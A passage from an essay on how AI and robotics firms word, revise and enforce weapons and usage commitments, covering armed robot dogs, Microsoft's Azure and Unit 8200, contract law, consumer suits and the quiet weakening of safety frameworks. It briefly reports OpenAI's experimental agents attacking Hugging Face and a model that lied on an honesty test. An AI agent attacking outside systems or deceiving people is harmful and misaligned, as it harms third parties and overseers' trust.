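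The words "when possible" qualify only the promise to review customers, but those reviews are how a company would learn of a breach. When Spot went on general sale in 2020, it cost about $75,000, enough to cover the cost of reviewing a buyer. Unitree's Go1 started at $2,700. A company that sells cheap robots in bulk through resellers will seldom find a review possible, but that is a result of how it chose to sell them. Even Boston Dynamics said it had not known in advance about the French exercise, because a distributor had supplied the robots. Open Robotics could hardly review its users at all, since anyone may download its main software and use it for any purpose.

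### Robot dogs with rifles

In 2023 US Marines in California tested an anti-tank rocket launcher mounted on a robot dog that appeared to be a Unitree Go1. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers on a joint exercise with Cambodia sending a robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back into a building. Observers identified the robot as one of Unitree's.

Unitree said that it did not sell its products to the Chinese military. That may be true, and it would answer a charge that the company had armed the robot or sold it to soldiers who planned to arm it. But an army can buy from a reseller. The denial also left open whether Unitree would try to trace the robot, or refuse it parts and software updates, now that the armed robot had been widely seen.

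The other five signatories do not appear to have made any joint response. Their letter had not provided for inspections or for expelling a member. Boston Dynamics had by then backed a 2023 Massachusetts bill that would make it illegal to arm robots, with exceptions that include the US military. The main pressure on Unitree came from leaders of the House committee on competition with China, who in 2025 asked the Pentagon and other agencies to investigate the company's military ties.

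### Seeing and stopping

Microsoft could stop the Israeli unit, at least on Azure, because the recordings were on its own servers. But it could not see them, partly because it had promised its customers not to look. Unitree could see the rifle on its robot on television, but had no obvious way to take the robot back.

A remote off switch would have solved Unitree's problem, but buyers do not want a supplier to be able to take control of their machines, whatever its reasons. Security researchers reported in 2025 that Unitree's Go1 robot had shipped with an undisclosed remote-access service, and American lawmakers held this against the company. The US government now requires its agencies to make sure that AI suppliers cannot disable the systems its armed forces depend on.

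The robot pledge could be read as a guarantee that no signatory's robot would carry a gun, which Unitree could not have kept while selling cheap machines to strangers. It could also be read as a promise not to help knowingly, which was easy to keep, and easier the less the company asked its buyers. Microsoft's terms can be read in the same two ways. Smith wrote that Microsoft does "not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians". If the reporting is right, that was untrue for about three years as a description of how Azure was used. As a statement about what the company knowingly allowed, it may have been true until The Guardian published its report, or only until somebody in the Israeli office worked out what the audio files were.

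A fairer reading of both promises would require each company to use whatever means of checking it has. Microsoft could tell from its own billing, without opening any files, that an intelligence unit was storing enormous amounts of data in the Netherlands. Unitree could check serial numbers and ask its resellers where the robots went. The robot makers came close to accepting such a duty when they promised to review customers, but each company decides for itself what is possible. Microsoft's new checks are a step in the same direction, but they are internal procedures, and its terms give the Palestinians whose calls were on its servers no right to request one.

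## Who can hold a company to its words, and how drafters close gaps

Unit 8200 stored Palestinians' calls on Microsoft's servers. Those Palestinians had a great deal at stake in Microsoft's terms, but only Microsoft and its customer had agreed to them. Most people who care about a weapons commitment are also not parties to it.

### Why the public usually cannot sue

In American law, an outsider can enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give the outsider that right. In *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the US Supreme Court showed how hard this is when the government is a party. Drug companies had signed agreements with the federal health department that capped what they could charge certain clinics and hospitals. Santa Clara County, which ran some of these facilities, sued the companies for overcharging. The county lost, even though the agreements named such facilities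 as the recipients of the discount, because the agreements only repeated duties that a statute already imposed, and Congress had not allowed the facilities to sue under the statute.

That reasoning closely fits OpenAI's Pentagon contract, because the published clauses mostly repeat existing law and Pentagon policy. If an agency fed an American's location records to the model, that person would probably have no claim under the contract. Anthropic's two exceptions went further than the law, so *Astra* would be a weaker obstacle to a claim based on them. An outsider would still have to show that the parties meant to give outsiders a right to sue. The Court did not decide whether a government agency could write such a right into a contract.

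Usage policies are even harder for outsiders to enforce. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) applies to "anyone who uses Anthropic's products and services", and the company says in it that it will update the rules as technology and risks change. If an army breaks such a policy to plan a strike on a village, it has broken a promise to the company but none to the villagers, and the company may decide to do nothing about it.

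### What the company and its customer can claim

The parties to a contract can sue, and a supplier has more room to restrict the government than it seemed from the argument over Anthropic. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement lawyer who criticised OpenAI's amendment, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that contractors routinely limit the government's use of their products. When an agency buys AI as ordinary commercial software, the seller's standard terms, including its usage policy, are the starting point. The same usually holds when an agency adds an AI assistant to office software it already licenses. An army office that switches on such an assistant may therefore have accepted a ban on weapons work without anyone there having read it.

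In early 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for many civilian agencies, proposed a clause that would bar AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's discretionary policies. The clause would override any conflicting terms in the supplier's commercial agreement, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*.

The Pentagon's 2025 awards to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were instead "other transactions", agreements for research and prototypes that are exempt from the normal procurement rules, so their terms are whatever the two sides negotiate. Tillipman points out that these agreements also fall outside the Contract Disputes Act, which gives ordinary contractors a procedure for pursuing claims. If the agreement sets out no procedure of its own, a company that thinks the Pentagon has crossed a limit may have no settled way to complain. But a company with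 enough bargaining power could negotiate a faster way to settle disputes than ordinary contractors get.

Tillipman also distinguishes what a clause forbids from what it lets someone enforce. This distinction is the best defence of contract terms that merely repeat the law. OpenAI normally could not sue the government for violating other people's Fourth Amendment rights. But if its contract repeats the Fourth Amendment, OpenAI can claim that such a violation breaks the contract, and it says it could then terminate the agreement.

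Termination is a crude remedy because it withdraws the whole product, and only after the forbidden use has happened. It may also be unavailable. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

### False statements to the public

Consumer protection law does not depend on a contract. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after the company's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public with assurances about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies. Florida had sued in June under the state's deceptive practices law (EPIC's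 *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

These cases aren't about weapons, but the legal theory could extend to weapons commitments. A company that published "We will not supply AI for weapons" while selling targeting software would be misleading its customers. Loose wording makes a commitment easier to stretch and a misleading statement harder to prove. A regulator can show that a claim about a sealed test environment was false, but almost no conduct would falsify a promise of "appropriate human oversight".

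The FTC may also be able to act against quiet edits. In February 2024 the agency warned companies that it may be unfair or deceptive to loosen their data practices and tell people only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive* (2024). The warning concerned personal data, which customers have already handed over when the terms change, so someone who chose a chatbot because its maker refused military work has a weaker complaint. The company could also end the deception by openly deleting the pledge, which would not give the subscriber what they wanted.

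Investigators also have trouble getting the facts. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. An investigator asking about classified work would presumably get less. The FTC is also part of the same government that wants suppliers to drop their limits.

*California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, comes closer to making published commitments binding because it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. But its definition of "catastrophic risk" leaves out "lawful activity of the federal government", so it doesn't cover most Pentagon uses.

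Shareholders can also sue over a false statement if it would have mattered to a reasonable investor. American courts usually dismiss claims based on vague, optimistic language, which they call "puffery". Investors must also show that they lost money, but defence contracts tend to raise share prices. Shareholders' more realistic options are to vote or to write letters, like the one that 60 investors sent Microsoft.

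### Employees and reporters

Employees have no legal power over a weapons commitment, but they have had more influence than anyone else outside management. They forced Google to write its 2018 pledge and helped push OpenAI to amend its contract within days. Their influence depends on how badly the company needs them and on whether they know what it is doing. Google's staff learned of the 2026 classified agreement too late to stop it.

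The law only partly protects workers who speak up. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that SB 53 protects workers who report dangers from a catastrophic risk or violations of the law's rules on large models. Because of the exclusion for federal activity, an engineer who reported that a model was choosing targets for the Pentagon might not be protected. If the work were classified, telling a journalist could be a crime.

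Reporters can't enforce these commitments, but they supply most of the facts that others need. Microsoft cut off Unit 8200's services only after The Guardian's report, and The Intercept had to sue to get contracts, which arrived with whole sections blacked out. US freedom of information law covers records held by federal agencies but not a company's own files, such as the internal reviews in which Google decided what "principal purpose" meant.

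### How often companies change their promises quietly

Google's 2025 blog post did not mention that the company had dropped its weapons ban, and OpenAI's changelog described the removal of "military and warfare" only as making its rules clearer. Research on another kind of commitment suggests that such lapses are not unusual. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will judge whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Zhu collected 43 versions from twelve developers, traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions, and checked whether a reader could learn what had changed from each company's own account of a revision.

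Eight of the revisions, containing 392 material changes in total, came with an account of what had changed. For 64% of these changes, a reader could not have learned from the account that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. That figure includes changes mentioned only as part of a general theme, such as less prescriptive safeguards. The accounts left out 30% of the changes entirely. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them.

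Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies did not identify 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. Google DeepMind, for example, had tied one danger threshold to AI research running at about twice "2020–2024 rates". It replaced this with "historical rates" and said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

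The direction of the finding is more certain than the exact percentages. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models disagreed most about whether an account had announced a change fully or only partly, which affects the 64% but not the 30%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also cautions that a company may simplify its public text while its internal practice stays the same or improves. Safety frameworks are not weapons commitments, but the same companies write both and can revise both alone. Since safety frameworks also get closer scrutiny, there is little reason to expect usage policies to be handled better.

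There is less evidence on usage policies. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) gave a month's notice of new rules and summarised "some of the changes". *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* noted that the summary didn't highlight a rewritten weapons clause, which now named some of the most dangerous weapons. So companies also leave out changes that tighten their rules. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Governance*, a commercial tracker, counted six significant changes to OpenAI's governance documents in the seven months from March 2026, but it rates changes by their effect on consumers, so the count is weak evidence about weapons rules.

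Companies can make changes easier to find by publishing a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, the redline showed all five material changes, while the written summaries published beside it missed two. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions but not for the largest. Neither California's law nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires redlines, so a company can comply with either and still leave readers to find the edits themselves. California's law calls for a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the European code calls for a changelog.

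### Redrafting the pledge

The hypothetical pledge "We will not supply AI for weapons" left six questions open. A drafter can answer most of them in three steps, each of which makes the promise harder to keep.

The first step adds definitions and examples:

> We, and every company we control, will not supply AI that finds, ranks or tracks targets for an attack, or that guides a weapon to a target, whether we sell it directly or through others. A weapon is any device or code that someone uses to injure people, destroy property or disable infrastructure. For example, we will not supply software that picks vehicles out of drone footage for a strike. We may supply software that summarises repair manuals or schedules ammunition deliveries.

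This wording settles whom the pledge binds, what counts as a weapon and how close to the harm the AI must be. The examples help because a salesperson can compare a real order with them. Zhu, drawing on a standard guide to legal drafting, treats a list after "including" as part of a rule's scope and a list after "for example" as illustration. Because the pledge uses "for example", the company could later drop the drone example without changing the rule. The usual risk with examples is that readers assume anything not listed is allowed.

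The definition also has a drawback that was not apparent in the vague version. It bars software that helps an interceptor hit an incoming missile, a use that many opponents of AI weapons would accept. A company that wants to do such work now has to write an exception and defend it in public. The text still does not cover a planner who drafts a strike with an ordinary chat assistant, prevent its meaning from changing over time, or name anyone to decide disputes.

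The second step deals with customers and time:

> No customer may use any of our products for anything this rule forbids us to supply, and every customer must impose the rule on anyone it supplies. Each contract contains the rule as it stood on the day of signing. Later changes to our policies, or to any law or government policy, do not loosen it. "Weapon" includes kinds invented after the day of signing. We will publish any change to our standard rule 90 days before it takes effect, marked against the old text.

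The office assistant is now covered. So is the moving reference, since the text states outright what OpenAI had to argue its contract implied.

Fixing the date has drawbacks. A mistake in the text lasts as long as the contract, and a company with hundreds of customers would have to track many editions of its own rule. The notice period slows the company's response when it discovers a new kind of misuse. Letting it tighten the rule at once would help, but people would then argue about which changes tighten it, and some edits both tighten and loosen it. Notice is at least practical. Anthropic gave a month in 2025, and it had posted its policy of 12 November 2026 by 21 October, when ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* captured it. But notice only delays a change and gives critics time to object. Nobody can yet see whether customers comply, and the company still decides what "for an attack"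 means.

The third step adds inspection and an outside judge:

> The customer will keep records of how it uses our AI, and independent inspectors with security clearance may examine them twice a year. If the inspectors, the customer or we believe that a use breaks the rule, a panel of three people who work for neither side will decide within 30 days, and the customer will suspend the use until the panel decides. The panel will publish its reasons, leaving out secret information. The parties intend that the inspectors may enforce the panel's decisions in court.

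Under this draft, someone other than the company or the army decides, and can get the information needed to do so. Parts of this arrangement already exist. Anthropic's *K12 terms*, for schools, require customers to answer reasonable requests for information that verify how they use the service. The ABM Treaty had a standing commission, although it had no judge and needed both governments to agree. The draft's last sentence responds to *Astra* by stating an intention to let an outsider sue, but it is uncertain whether an American court would enforce that against the Pentagon.

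This draft would fail in practice because of its suspension clause. No army will stop using a system in the middle of a war while a three-person panel deliberates, and Hegseth already regarded Anthropic's much weaker terms as a veto. A military buyer might sign a version that let the panel rule afterwards and bind the parties the next time. The first strike would still go ahead, which is a real loss, but the parties would have a ruling on what the words meant, which the dispute over Claude never produced.

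Even the full draft has gaps that no contract can close. The company and the customer can agree to delete the wording, the company can leave it out of its next contract, and a competitor can offer the same army a model with no limits. Only a statute binds all suppliers, and changing it takes a public vote. Tillipman criticizes what she calls "regulation by contract", arguing that private bargaining has replaced this kind of lawmaking on surveillance and targeting. Statutes are slow to pass, however, and a legislature that writes a bad definition may take years to correct it.

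### When precise rules go wrong

Many people who work on AI policy would object to making commitments more precise, because precise rules age quickly and show a company exactly how far it can go. The Soviet SS-19 fell between "light" and "heavy" missiles, and AI companies have produced similar cases.

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, describes how xAI applied one of its commitments. In August 2025 xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding. A later model scored 49%, just under the limit. A precise limit also puts pressure on the people who measure whether a model has crossed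 it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, has said that the framework created "enormous" pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities. The redrafted weapons pledge would probably put similar pressure on the person deciding whether a program "ranks" targets or only "sorts" images.

But companies can also avoid loosely worded rules, and this is harder to catch. In February 2026 OpenAI released a model that it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity, a rating that appeared to require extra safeguards under its framework. It told critics that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods. Two outside analysts found no ambiguity, and no independent body existed to settle the point. xAI's excuse looks worse than OpenAI's because anyone can see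 that 71.9 is more than 50, though neither company faced serious consequences.

The stronger objection is that lists of forbidden uses become outdated. A list written in 2018 would have missed models that write and run their own attack code. Drafters usually handle this by stating the purpose in general terms, adding specific examples, and giving someone the power to apply that purpose to new cases. This works only if that person is independent. Google's 2018 pledge had a general statement and a review process, but the reviewers answered to managers who wanted the business.

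A law that holds companies only to what they choose to publish gives them a reason to publish less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the company's voluntary framework, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary framework, which the law did not cover, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central one, a commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Gallagher prefers the model used in accounting, where an expert body overseen by a federal regulator writes the standards that auditors apply to companies. For weapons, the regulator would have to be independent of the Pentagon, and Congress has not proposed one.
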